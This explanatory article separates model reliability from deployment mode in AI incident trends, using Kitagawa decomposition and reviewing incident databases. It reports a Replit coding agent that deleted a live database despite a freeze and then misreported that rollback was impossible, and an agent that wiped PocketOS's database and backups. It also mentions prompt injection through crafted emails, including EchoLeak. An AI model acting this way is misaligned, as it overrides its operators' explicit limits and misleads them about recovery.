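# Separating model reliability from deployment mode in AI incident trends

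## Why might AI incidents look more severe from one year to the next?

An AI incident is a reported or recorded event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm, or nearly did. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that the number of incidents grew 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. Over the same years, companies moved from AI products that answer questions towards products that run commands and edit files. The worsening record has at least two possible explanations. The models may have become less reliable, or they may be at least as reliable as before but now work in places where a mistake causes harm before anyone sees it.

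### Two cases

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's answer, a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page linked in the same answer, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought two last-minute tickets, and the airline would not refund the difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

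In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task itself by running programs and using other tools.) Lemkin had put the project under a freeze, with instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then produced a message that a rollback would not work. Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

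The Air Canada error involved a few hundred dollars, and the Replit error involved a company's live database. To conclude that the Replit agent ran on a less reliable model, one would need each system's error rate, such as wrong answers per fare question and bad commands per command run. Neither the ruling nor Fortune's article gives these rates. Ideally, both models would also be compared on the same task, since answering a question about refunds is very different from looking after a database. The Air Canada case may not have involved a model at all. The tribunal remarked that the airline had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. If it followed a script into which an employee had typed the wrong sentence, the two cases can't be used to compare models.

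The agent's two errors in the Replit episode make a better comparison. It deleted the data, and it gave Lemkin false information about whether he could get the data back. The false information is the same sort of error as the Air Canada chatbot's. Lemkin checked it, found it wrong and lost some time. Nobody had a chance to check the deletion before it happened. So the same system made one error that did little harm and another that could have done a great deal, and the main difference was whether a person could check the error before it took effect.

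That difference is what *deployment mode* refers to: how much a system may do without a person. In advisory mode, the system only produces output, and a person decides whether to act on it, as Moffatt did when he bought the tickets. In approval-gated mode, the system acts, but a person must confirm each consequential step. In autonomous mode, it acts without such confirmation. Lemkin had asked for an approval gate in writing, but the agent could still act without confirmation, so in practice it was autonomous.

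A model's *failure rate* is how often it errs per opportunity, whether or not anyone catches the error. *Reliability* is its tendency to behave correctly under fixed conditions, so a lower failure rate means higher reliability. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, measured in tasks, conversations or miles. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, and it depends on both the failure rate and what people and safeguards catch in time. *Severity* is how much harm one incident does. *Reporting propensity* is the chance that somebody notices and records an incident. If Air Canada's chatbot had given a thousand customers the same wrong answer and only Moffatt had gone to a tribunal, there would have been a thousand failures but only one entry in the public record.

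### What the two main databases hold

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents both start from the news. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and editors merge all the coverage of one event into a single entry. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton, Pittaras and colleagues (2024) trace the idea partly to the CVE program, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. They counted over 750 incidents with more than 3,000 reports in September 2024. By mid-2026 the number of incidents was 1,460, according to Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. A small pool of 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

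*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system had a role, and tells editors to record public allegations without ruling on every factual claim. A wrong chatbot answer that nobody relied on usually does not qualify, and neither does a dangerous malfunction that the system's own safeguard stopped. But an agent that runs the wrong command has probably caused an event that could qualify. When AI systems move from giving advice to taking action, the count will therefore rise even if the failure rate stays the same.

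The other collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and is mostly automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One language model filters out groups that look unrelated to AI harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have. A third model uses the three top-ranked articles to write the title, the summary and labels such as harm type and severity. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's own results page listed about 17,048 incidents and hazards combined, with the newest entry dated 16 September 2026.

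Not every entry in the monitor is a distinct incident, so it doesn't give a wider view of the same thing. The pipeline attaches articles to an event for only four days, and later coverage is likely to enter as a separate event. The monitor also includes general stories about a type of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, they found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general stories. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so a trend that spans that date may partly reflect the change of software.

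The two databases also define incidents differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on what an AI incident is as of July 2025. The paper's working definition includes near misses, which would count as hazards in the monitor.

Severity is harder to judge from these records than frequency. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the scale that the monitor used until November 2024, which rated incidents as death, serious injury, non-physical harm, or hazard. A $650 refund and a wiped company database get the same rating on that scale. The classifier that assigned the ratings scored 76% on both precision and recall. Labels based on early reporting can also turn out to be wrong. The explanatory text in OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss,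 though Lemkin got the data back.

### Four explanations for one rising line

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, gives four possible reasons why reported harms might double in a year: systems fail more often, reporting has improved, detection has improved, or deployment has doubled. Mengesha and colleagues list three factors that raw counts mix together: reporting propensity, exposure, and the frequency of harm per unit of exposure. Neither list separates out a change in deployment mode, which falls under harm per unit of exposure. That rate rises if the model errs more, but also if it errs just as often with nobody checking. Separating these two causes gives four explanations: models fail more, use has grown, more systems act without a human check, or a larger share of incidents is reported.

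Any of the four explanations can produce the same trend. In the invented figures below, a tool handles a million tasks in its first year, with 20 recorded incidents. Each later row changes one thing.

| | Tasks | Errors per 1,000 tasks | Errors caught before harm | Harmful events that reach the record | Incidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million | 1 | 90% | 20% | 20 |
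| Models fail more | 1 million | **2** | 90% | 20% | 40 |
| Use has grown | **2 million** | 1 | 90% | 20% | 40 |
| More systems act | 1 million | 1 | **80%** | 20% | 40 |
| More is reported | 1 million | 1 | 90% | **40%** | 40 |

Someone who sees only the last column cannot tell the later rows apart. All four things also happen in the real world.

**Models fail more.** On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the episode as an example of a system factor, a cause in an AI's training or design that is present wherever the AI is used. OpenAI said that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. An update like that can raise the failure rate while users and permissions stay the same. To fix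 it, the developer has to withdraw the update or train the model differently. Tighter permissions would not help a person who takes bad advice from a flattering model.

**Use has grown.** Waymo, the robotaxi company, announced 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and over 200 million in February 2026, in posts that Mengesha and colleagues cite. At a constant rate of mishaps per mile, those seven months or so would produce as many mishaps as all the company's earlier years. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), the AI Incident Database's review of its additions from May to July 2026, lists at least six entries for Waymo cars, including one for a car that drove into a flooded road and one for a car that obstructed an ambulance. These entries alone are very weak evidence of whether the cars are getting better or worse.

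As use grows, the worst incident of the year also tends to be more severe, even if the typical incident does not change. Suppose one incident in a thousand is a disaster. A year with 100 incidents has roughly a 10% chance of including a disaster, and a year with 1,000 incidents has a 63% chance. Headlines focus on the worst incidents, so some of the apparent rise in severity may come only from there being more incidents. If so, there may be no reason to change the models or their permissions. The total harm still grows, and Mengesha and colleagues would weigh it against any harm the systems prevent.

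Incidents may look more severe because more AI systems now act directly instead of advising a person. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Misreading a routine task is an ordinary error. In advisory mode, it would have put a bad command on an engineer's screen, and the engineer might have noticed it, but here the deletion happened too quickly for anyone to notice. Ezell and colleagues class excessive tool access as a contextual factor, meaning a condition of the particular deployment. The remedy is to change the deployment by keeping backups out of the agent's reach or requiring a person to confirm deletions.

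**More incidents are reported.** The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to the earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), and 148 between May and July. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, where Atherton had come across reports of AI-generated media around an election and then searched back through the local press. Many of the events dated from 2025, and he warns readers not to take the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurred. Those 15 entries equal more than a third of the increase between the two batches, though the earlier batch may have had clusters of its own.

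Changes in reporting can raise or lower recorded severity. A more thorough search finds more minor local cases, which lowers the average. Press attention raises it because news-based databases favour acute and dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Coverage also shifts between themes. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that the share of some rises while others fade or come and go. If reporting explains the whole increase in severity, the increase does not call for new fixes to the models or their permissions.

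People can disagree about the cause of even a single event. The AI Incident Database's entry for the Replit deletion, *Incident 1152*, has the machine-assigned label "Lack of capability or robustness", which attributes the failure to the model. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better rollback, and a planning-only mode, which is equivalent to advisory mode. None of these would make the model err less often. Both diagnoses are defensible, because the deletion would have been avoided if the model had been reliable enough to respect the freeze or if the database had been locked. Nobody can divide the blame within one event, but over a year of events one can at least ask how many would still have happened if the models had stayed the same and only their permissions had changed.

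## How is a change in harm divided between failure rates and deployment mode?

A change in AI harm can be divided the way demographers divide a change in a death rate. A town's death rate can rise because its people have become less healthy or because its population has grown older, and the total looks the same either way. Demographers separate the two causes by calculating a death rate for each age group, then working out how much of the change comes from those rates and how much from the sizes of the groups. For AI harm, deployment modes take the place of age groups.

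### The harm formula and an invented example

For each mode, multiply the number of tasks by the incidents per task and by the mean severity of an incident, here in dollars. Adding up the modes gives the total:

total harm = sum over modes of (tasks × incidents per task × mean severity)

Dividing by the number of tasks in all modes turns the first factor into the mode's share of use:

harm per task = sum over modes of (share of tasks × incidents per task × mean severity)

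Multiplying the last two factors gives the harm per task within one mode. Overall harm per task is the average of these values, weighted by each mode's share of tasks. It can rise even while harm per task falls in every mode, if enough use moves into the most harmful mode.

The invented numbers below illustrate this. "Acting" covers both approval-gated and autonomous use. From year 1 to year 2, use quadruples, acting grows from 5% to 40% of use, the incident rate in each mode halves, and the harm per incident in each mode stays the same.

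| Invented figures | Year 1, advisory | Year 1, acting | Year 2, advisory | Year 2, acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 950,000 | 50,000 | 2,400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 tasks | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents | 1,900 | 200 | 2,400 | 3,200 |
| Mean severity | $10 | $500 | $10 | $500 |
| Total harm | $19,000 | $100,000 | $24,000 | $1,600,000 |
| Harm per task | $0.02 | $2.00 | $0.01 | $1.00 |

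In this example, a task in either mode was half as likely to end in an incident as the year before. An analyst with only the yearly totals would see incidents rise from 2,100 to 5,600, mean severity from about $57 to $290, and harm per task from $0.119 to $0.406, and might naturally conclude that the systems had become more dangerous. Mean severity rose because acting incidents, which cost fifty times as much as advisory ones, went from about 10% of all incidents to 57%.

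One total, incidents per 10,000 tasks, correctly shows a decrease. It fell by a third, from 21 to 14. The rate within each mode fell by half, but the total fell less because more of the work had moved to the mode with the higher incident rate.

### Kitagawa's decomposition

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the standard way of splitting such a change in 1955, in a paper called *Components of a Difference between Two Rates*. According to Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, she never used the word "decomposition" herself, though that is what everyone now calls the method. Her two-part version has one term for the mix and one for the rates:

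mix term = sum over modes of (change in the mode's share × its average harm per task over the two years)

rate term = sum over modes of (change in the mode's harm per task × its average share over the two years)

In the example, the acting share rises by 35 percentage points, and an acting task does $1.50 of harm on average over the two years, which gives +$0.525. The advisory share falls by 35 points, and an advisory task does $0.015 of harm on average, which gives −$0.005. The mix term is the sum of the two, +$0.520.

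Harm per acting task falls by $1.00 and the average acting share is 22.5%, which contributes −$0.225 to the rate term. Harm per advisory task falls by $0.01 and the average advisory share is 77.5%, which contributes −$0.008. The rate term is therefore −$0.233. The rate and deployment-mode terms add up exactly to the $0.287 rise.

The change in mode mix raised harm per task by 52 cents, and the lower rates reduced it by 23 cents. The rate term covers everything that changes harm per task within a mode, including safeguards and the choice of tasks as well as the model.

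Turning these terms into percentages would be a mistake here because the two effects have opposite signs. In the AI example, the mode mix would account for 181% of the rise and the rates for −81%, which is harder to understand than the dollar amounts. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives percentages for a gap in earnings, but remarks that they are meaningful because both effects there are positive.

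An analyst who lacks mode labels can still split harm per task into incidents per task and mean severity. Under Das Gupta's two-factor formula, which also uses averages as weights, the fall in incidents per task contributes −$0.121 and the rise in mean severity contributes +$0.408. Both numbers are correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude from the severity figure that each kind of incident had become more expensive. None had, and all of the $0.408 comes from the shift towards acting mode.

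Mode labels let the analyst separate severity properly. Suppose the acting incidents in year 2 had cost $600 each, perhaps because companies had connected agents to more valuable systems. Harm per task would then have risen by $0.367. Das Gupta's three-factor formula multiplies the change in each factor by a weighted average of the products of the other two, with a weight of one third for each product of same-year values and one sixth for each product that mixes the years. Summed over the modes, the effects are +$0.566 for the mode mix, −$0.261 for the incident rates and +$0.062 for the cost of each incident.

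### Why the split depends on the convention

Kitagawa also had a version with three parts. It measures each change from the starting year, so the mix term uses year 1's rates and the rate term uses year 1's mix. The two terms then fail to add up to the total, and the remainder is the interaction. Other analysts let one factor change first and the other second. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) presents Kitagawa's method in this sequential form, with the composition changing at the old rates and the rates then changing at the new composition. On the invented numbers, the conventions give these results (the second row misses the total by a tenth of a cent because of rounding):

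| Convention | Mode mix | Rates | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of both years as weights | +$0.520 | −$0.233 | none |
| Year 1 as weights | +$0.693 | −$0.060 | −$0.347 |
| Mix changes first, then rates | +$0.693 | −$0.406 | none |
| Rates change first, then mix | +$0.347 | −$0.060 | none |

With year 1 as the base, the rate term is tiny because only 5% of year 1's tasks were in acting mode, so halving the acting rate would have prevented little harm. The mix term is large because it counts all the new acting work at year 1's rate of $2.00 of harm a task, when the actual rate was only $1.00. The interaction term contains this difference, which the other two terms leave out.

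The interaction is often small enough to ignore. In Das Gupta's example, the US crude birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988. With 1940 as the base, lower birth rates within age and sex groups account for 2.940 points of the decline and the change in the population's make-up for 0.620. Together these exceed the actual decline by only 0.024, which is the size of the interaction. In the AI example, the interaction is larger than the entire change in harm per task. It is the product of two changes, and both are large here, since the acting share grew eightfold in the same year that the rates halved.

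Das Gupta would remove the interaction by using averages, arguing that there is no reason to make 1940 the standard in the birth-rate example and that four factors would produce as many as 11 interaction terms to interpret. Das Gupta also quotes Kitagawa's argument that rates and composition seldom change independently, so the average composition over the period is a logical set of weights.

Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, takes the opposite view and would show the interaction separately. The paper draws on the economist Martin Biewen's arguments that a sequential split depends on which factor the analyst assumes changed first, which is often unknown, and that the interaction is a joint effect that belongs to neither factor. Naszodi compares it to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it would be silly to credit the pleasure of drinking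 it to whichever was added second.

The first argument counts against the sequential rows of the table but not against Kitagawa's averages. Her mix term, +$0.520, is the midpoint between the mix terms for the two orders, and her rate term is also a midpoint, so she doesn't need to assume an order. The second argument does count against her averages, because they split the interaction equally between the two factors, and the only reason for an equal split is symmetry.

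The choice of scheme can change a term's sign. Naszodi studied the share of couples with the same level of education in five countries, separating the effect of people's changing preferences from that of the changing numbers of educated men and women. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of preferences was negative on its own but positive once the interaction was added. For the United States and Portugal, the choice made no important difference.

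The signs are the same in all four rows of the AI table, but they might have differed if the rates in the two modes had moved in opposite directions. Suppose harm per advisory task had halved as before, while harm per acting task had risen from $2.00 to $2.10. With year 1's mix as weights, the rate term would be about −$0.005, a slight improvement. With year 2's mix, it would be +$0.034, because the acting mode has eight times as much weight. An analyst could therefore make the systems appear safer or more dangerous by choosing which number to publish.

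*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) decomposes a change across groups of jobs. It uses the three-part version for its main results and gives the symmetric two-part version in an appendix. Reporting both seems a good habit for incident trends too, since the second table takes almost no extra work.

Some of the disagreement goes away when there is a specific decision to make. A regulator in year 2 who is considering a return to year 1's permissions would compare today's harm per task, $0.406, with the roughly $0.060 that today's systems would produce under the old mix, a saving of $0.347 per task. A developer who wants to know how much harm lower incident rates prevented in year 2 would compare $0.406 with the $0.812 that the new mix would have produced at the old rates, a difference that is also $0.406. Each difference is right for its own question, but the two are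 not parts of one total.

*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) also describes versions of the decomposition that multiply factors, whereas Kitagawa's 1955 version adds them. In the example, total harm rose 13.6-fold, from $119,000 to $1,624,000. This is the product of a factor of 4 for growth in use, 6.8 for the change in mode mix, and 0.5 for the lower rates. There is no interaction to divide between the factors because the rates fell by the same proportion in both modes. If they had fallen by different proportions, the choice of weights would matter again.

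### Standardization and Simpson's paradox

Standardization means recomputing an average as if two groups or periods had the same mix. Keiding and Clayton trace its direct form to a dispute in London in the winter of 1843–44. Edwin Chadwick had proposed comparing the health of districts by their average age at death. F. G. P. Neison, an actuary, replied within a month that no two districts had the same age distribution, and calculated what each district's average age at death would have been if it had the same age distribution as London as a whole.

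In the AI example, with year 1's mix as the standard, harm per task stays at $0.119 for year 1 and becomes $0.060 for year 2. With year 2's mix as the standard, the figures are $0.812 and $0.406. Harm per task halves in both cases, although the gap in dollars is nearly seven times as large in the second. Keiding and Clayton quote a 1934 remark by the statistician Udny Yule that explains why the ratios agree: if the ratio is the same in every group, the choice of weights cannot change it. Kitagawa's rate term is the gap between the two years' standardized figures when the average mix is the standard.

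Real rates won't all change by the same ratio, so the choice of standard affects the result. In 1915 Karl Pearson and J. F. Tocher complained that different standard populations led to different answers and that any one of them would usually draw objections. Kitagawa warned that no single summary figure can replace a detailed comparison of the specific rates. An incident report that gives a standardized trend should therefore also give the rate for each mode.

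The example also shows Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are pooled. Harm per task halved in both advisory and acting mode but more than tripled overall. Yule described a closely related effect in 1903, in which a pattern in the pooled data disappears within the subgroups. Here, mean severity rose fivefold overall but did not change in either mode.

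As Keiding and Clayton point out, Edward Simpson's 1951 paper was more careful than the usual advice to trust the subgroups. It gave one table of numbers two meanings. In the first, the table compared patients who did and didn't get a treatment, split by sex. The treatment helped within each sex, but the benefit vanished in the pooled data, and the figures for each sex were the sensible ones. In the second, the table described a pack of cards that a baby had played with, split into clean and dirty cards. The baby liked red cards and court cards, so those had become dirtier. Within both the clean and the dirty cards, colour seemed to be related to whether a card was a court card, but that relation meant nothing, and the pooled table was the right one to read.

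Which figure to use for AI incidents depends on the question. Comparing within each mode shows whether systems fail more often on a given kind of work. The pooled figure of $0.406 is the right one for how much harm people suffered per task, because the $1.6 million of acting losses harmed people whether it came from worse models or wider permissions.

Another difficulty is deciding how many groups to split the data into. Keiding and Clayton reproduce a calculation that the Danish statistician Harald Westergaard published in 1882. In his data, 341 Danish doctors died between 1815 and 1870. Based on the death rates of all Danish men of the same ages, he would have expected 301 deaths, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many of the doctors lived in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where death rates were higher. Using separate rates for the capital, the towns and the countryside,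 he expected 392 deaths, which made the doctors look rather healthy. He advised splitting the data until further splits stopped changing the result.

Two modes may not be enough by that test. Suppose that in year 1 an approval-gated task caused $1 of harm on average and an autonomous one $6, and that 20% of acting tasks were autonomous. Average harm per acting task would then be $2.00, as in the table. If the autonomous share rose to 80% in year 2, that average would have risen to $5.00 at constant rates. It was only $1.00, so the rates must have fallen by about four fifths. The two-mode split would have shown a fall of only half, and the error would not have been visible in its table.

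### One very expensive incident

Every cost in the example so far is either $10 or $500. Real losses are often heavy-tailed, meaning a few events make up most of the total. If year 2 had one more incident, costing $10 million, the number of incidents would rise from 5,600 to 5,601, but mean severity would rise from $290 to about $2,075 and harm per task from $0.406 to $2.906. That incident would account for 86% of the year's harm.

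That one incident, out of 5,601, can also reverse the sign of either term in the decomposition. If it happened in acting mode, the rate term goes from −$0.233 to +$1.174, which looks like a steep decline in safety even though the incident rate in both modes still halved. If it happened in advisory mode, perhaps because a company followed bad advice on a large contract, the rate term is about +$3.00, and the mix term falls to −$0.209 because advisory use now looks more dangerous than acting use.

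A year without such an event can be just as misleading. Suppose that one acting incident in 10,000 costs $10 million and the rest cost $500, so the true mean is about $1,500. Even with year 2's 3,200 acting incidents, the chance of seeing a $10 million one is only 27%. In most years the analyst would see a mean of $500, but a single $10 million incident in year 2 would raise it to about $3,600.

Something similar has happened with real records. Mengesha and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database for their chatbot self-harm cases, using a language model to estimate how many instances each entry covered. They found two instances for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that did not describe individual events. One was based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on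 an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. These figures count instances rather than dollars, but the effect on the trend is the same.

There are several ways to make a severity trend less fragile. The table applies some of them to the invented figures.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 with the $10 million incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity | $57 | $290 | $2,075 |
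| Median severity | $10 | $500 | $500 |
| Mean severity, with each loss capped at $10,000 | $57 | $290 | $292 |
| Incidents above $100 per 10,000 tasks | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Incidents above $100 per 10,000 acting tasks | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The median, the cost of the middle incident when incidents are ranked by cost, is barely affected by the extreme event. But it is even more sensitive than the mean to the mix of deployment modes, and it rises fiftyfold between the two years because acting incidents went from a minority to a majority. Capping each loss works well in the example, but the cap is arbitrary, and the capped series alone would not show that a $10 million loss had occurred.

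Counting incidents above a fixed threshold also limits the effect of the extreme event, which adds only one to a count of 3,200. Such a count is easy to explain, and it may be less sensitive to changes in reporting, since large losses are probably more likely to be recorded in any year. But it still depends on the mode mix. In the example, the number of incidents above $100 rises fourfold per 10,000 tasks but halves per 10,000 acting tasks. Kitagawa's formula can separate the mix from the rates for threshold counts too. Of the rise of 6 incidents per 10,000 tasks, the mix contributes +10.5 and the rates −4.5.

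The choice of threshold also affects whether the incident rate rises or falls. At $5, every incident counts, and the rate per 10,000 tasks falls from 21 to 14. At $100, it rises from 2 to 8. At $1,000, the only incident in either year is the $10 million one. An analyst should fix the threshold before looking at the trend, or publish results for several. A threshold count also ignores how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so a $501 incident and a $10 million one count the same. A reasonable compromise is to use threshold counts within each mode for the trend, list the largest losses separately, and run the decomposition with and without them.

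### What data the method needs

Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that Kitagawa's formula requires only the rates and proportions for each group, not records of individual cases, so an organization could publish what the formula needs without exposing anyone's data. For AI incidents, a company would have to release the number of tasks, the number of incidents, and the mean cost of those incidents for each mode, but no logs.

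Dividing the change this way requires both the incidents and the exposure to be split by mode. Suppose an analyst has labelled every incident in the example by mode but doesn't know how many tasks ran in each. The analyst would see 200 acting incidents in year 1 and 3,200 in year 2, a sixteenfold rise. In the example, acting use grew 32-fold while the incident rate halved. But the analyst would see the same rise if acting use had grown only fourfold, keeping its share at 5%, and the incident rate had quadrupled.

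The opposite gap is easier to work around. If the analyst knows the exposure by mode but hasn't labelled year 2's incidents, indirect standardization can help by applying known rates to the new exposure and comparing the expected total with the actual one. At year 1's rates, year 2's tasks would have produced 4,800 advisory and 6,400 acting incidents, or 11,200 in all. The actual total was 5,600, half the expected number, so the method recovers the improvement without labels from year 2. English statisticians did something similar in 1905 to study the falling birth rate, because the official birth records did not include the mother's age. Keiding and Clayton report that they used Sweden's age-specific birth rates from 1891.

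Indirect standardization still needs one period with reliable rates for each mode, and it produces a single average that can hide opposite movements in the two modes. Yule considered it hardly a method of standardization at all for comparing several populations with each other. It also requires exposure by mode, which is the scarcer of the two kinds of data. According to Mengesha and colleagues, even overall figures on deployment and use either don't exist or aren't public for most types of AI harm.

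## Can recorded incidents be sorted by deployment mode?

To apply Kitagawa's method to real incidents, an analyst has to assign each one a deployment mode. The analyst should first exclude the many incidents in which the AI system worked as its user intended, because they aren't evidence about reliability or permissions. For example, a fake video of a politician made with an AI video generator may do a lot of harm, but the generator hasn't malfunctioned, and requiring a person to approve each video would change nothing.

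### Malfunction or misuse

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's AI Incident Tracker makes this split for the AI Incident Database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and labels its cause, type of risk and severity. According to the initiative, about half of the incidents are labeled "intentional", and the most common type of system is the deepfake video generator. An earlier version of the tracker attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of those reported in 2025.

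Another of the tracker's labels, "lack of capability or robustness", covers systems that fail to perform reliably. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents with this label fell between 2021 and 2025. That fall could reflect growth in intentional incidents rather than more reliable models, because both are shares of the same total and the intentional share rose in each of those years. If 40 of 100 incidents are malfunctions in one year and 60 of 300 in a later one, their share falls from 40% to 20% even though their number grows by half.

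Removing the intentional incidents before calculating the share would avoid this problem. An older run of the classifier, on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, covered 988 incidents, of which 416 were intentional, 560 unintentional and 12 neither. It attributed 253 to lack of capability or robustness, which is 26% of all the incidents but up to 45% of the unintentional ones. A reliability trend would have to start from the share of unintentional incidents, calculated for each year. Even that trend would not separate the model's reliability from the permissions it was given, because the label also covers cases like the Replit deletion.

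Only some intentional incidents should be excluded. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorts incidents into six mechanisms, three of them intentional: systems designed to do harm, misuse by the user, and attacks on an AI system by an outsider. The first two should be excluded, but attacks should stay because their outcomes depend on both model reliability and deployment mode. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in an email that an agent will read. Whether the agent obeys depends on the model, and how much damage follows depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Some cases will remain unclear because outsiders rarely know what a developer intended. Hoffmann treats harm as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise.

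The intent labels seem to be among the tracker's better ones. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On cause, which includes intent, every model matched the reviewers' agreed answers more often than the reviewers had matched each other. On severity, the reviewers' agreement score was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Ten incidents is a very small test, but Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, also found problems with severity ratings, estimating from spot checks that about 20% of the tool's ratings were one or two points away from a human's.

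### Autonomy levels in the AI Incident Database

The tracker does not label deployment mode. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that also published Hoffmann's report, came closer. Its annotators recorded how autonomously each system was operating at the time of the incident, on three levels that the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page defines. The numbers run from most to least autonomous:

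- Autonomy1: the system operates with no simultaneous human oversight, as a robotaxi does.
- Autonomy2: the system operates independently, but a person can watch and override it in real time, as with driver-assistance software.
- Autonomy3: the system makes no decisions itself and gives information to a person, who chooses whether to proceed. Air Canada's chatbot would belong here.

Two annotators classified each incident independently, so the labels are probably of decent quality, but they cover few incidents. CSET annotated nearly 300 between June 2022 and June 2024 and then discontinued the work. The AI Incident Database held 1,505 records in the snapshot taken on 17 June 2026 for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), so fewer than a fifth have an autonomy level. Hoffmann adds that CSET did not choose its original sample of more than 200 at random. The annotators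 also stopped a year before the Replit deletion, so the labels probably miss much of the move from advising to acting, which is what an analyst would most want to see in them.

The levels have no separate category for approval-gated use. A coding agent that shows an engineer a command and runs it only after the engineer clicks to approve it fits Autonomy3, because a person actively chooses to proceed. A chatbot that can't run anything falls in the same level. Autonomy1 and Autonomy2 separate systems that would both count as autonomous, since neither kind waits for confirmation.

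Wang and colleagues divide incidents by autonomy differently from CSET. They collected 695 incidents involving AI agents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and coded each as low or high autonomy. In the low band, the user is involved at each contribution the agent makes. In the high band, the agent leads and the user only delegates, observes, or approves what the agent proposes. An incident in which an engineer clicked "yes" to an agent's command would therefore usually fall in the high band, though it would be at CSET's least autonomous level. If someone combined the two sets of labels into one trend, approval-gated incidents would change category partway through.

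Wang and colleagues wanted finer categories but settled for two bands because incident reports rarely document approval requirements, background execution or the range of permitted actions consistently enough to code them. Better coding rules won't solve this, since the source material often lacks the information. A journalist who writes about a deleted database will report the loss but may never ask whether the tool had a confirmation setting and who had turned it off.

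Agent incidents are also hard to find because many reports never use the word "agent". Wang and colleagues searched by product name, by tag, and by the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. They then checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records the search had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of all that qualified. If reporters have become quicker to call a product an agent, this kind of search will find more agent incidents every year even if agents cause no more of them.

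### The Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed attempt so far to record autonomy. The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press, for events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records. Each record needed a retrievable source and a word-for-word quotation from it that supports the event. The registry excludes deepfakes, disputes over training data and tests for biased output, which removes much of the misuse at the start.

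Every record gets one of four autonomy labels, and Kumar and colleagues illustrate three of them with cases:

- **Assistant.** In EchoLeak, a 2025 demonstration, a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The user had started the session, and Copilot was not carrying out a task of its own.
- **Approval-gated copilot.** A consequential action or tool connection has to pass an explicit confirmation step.
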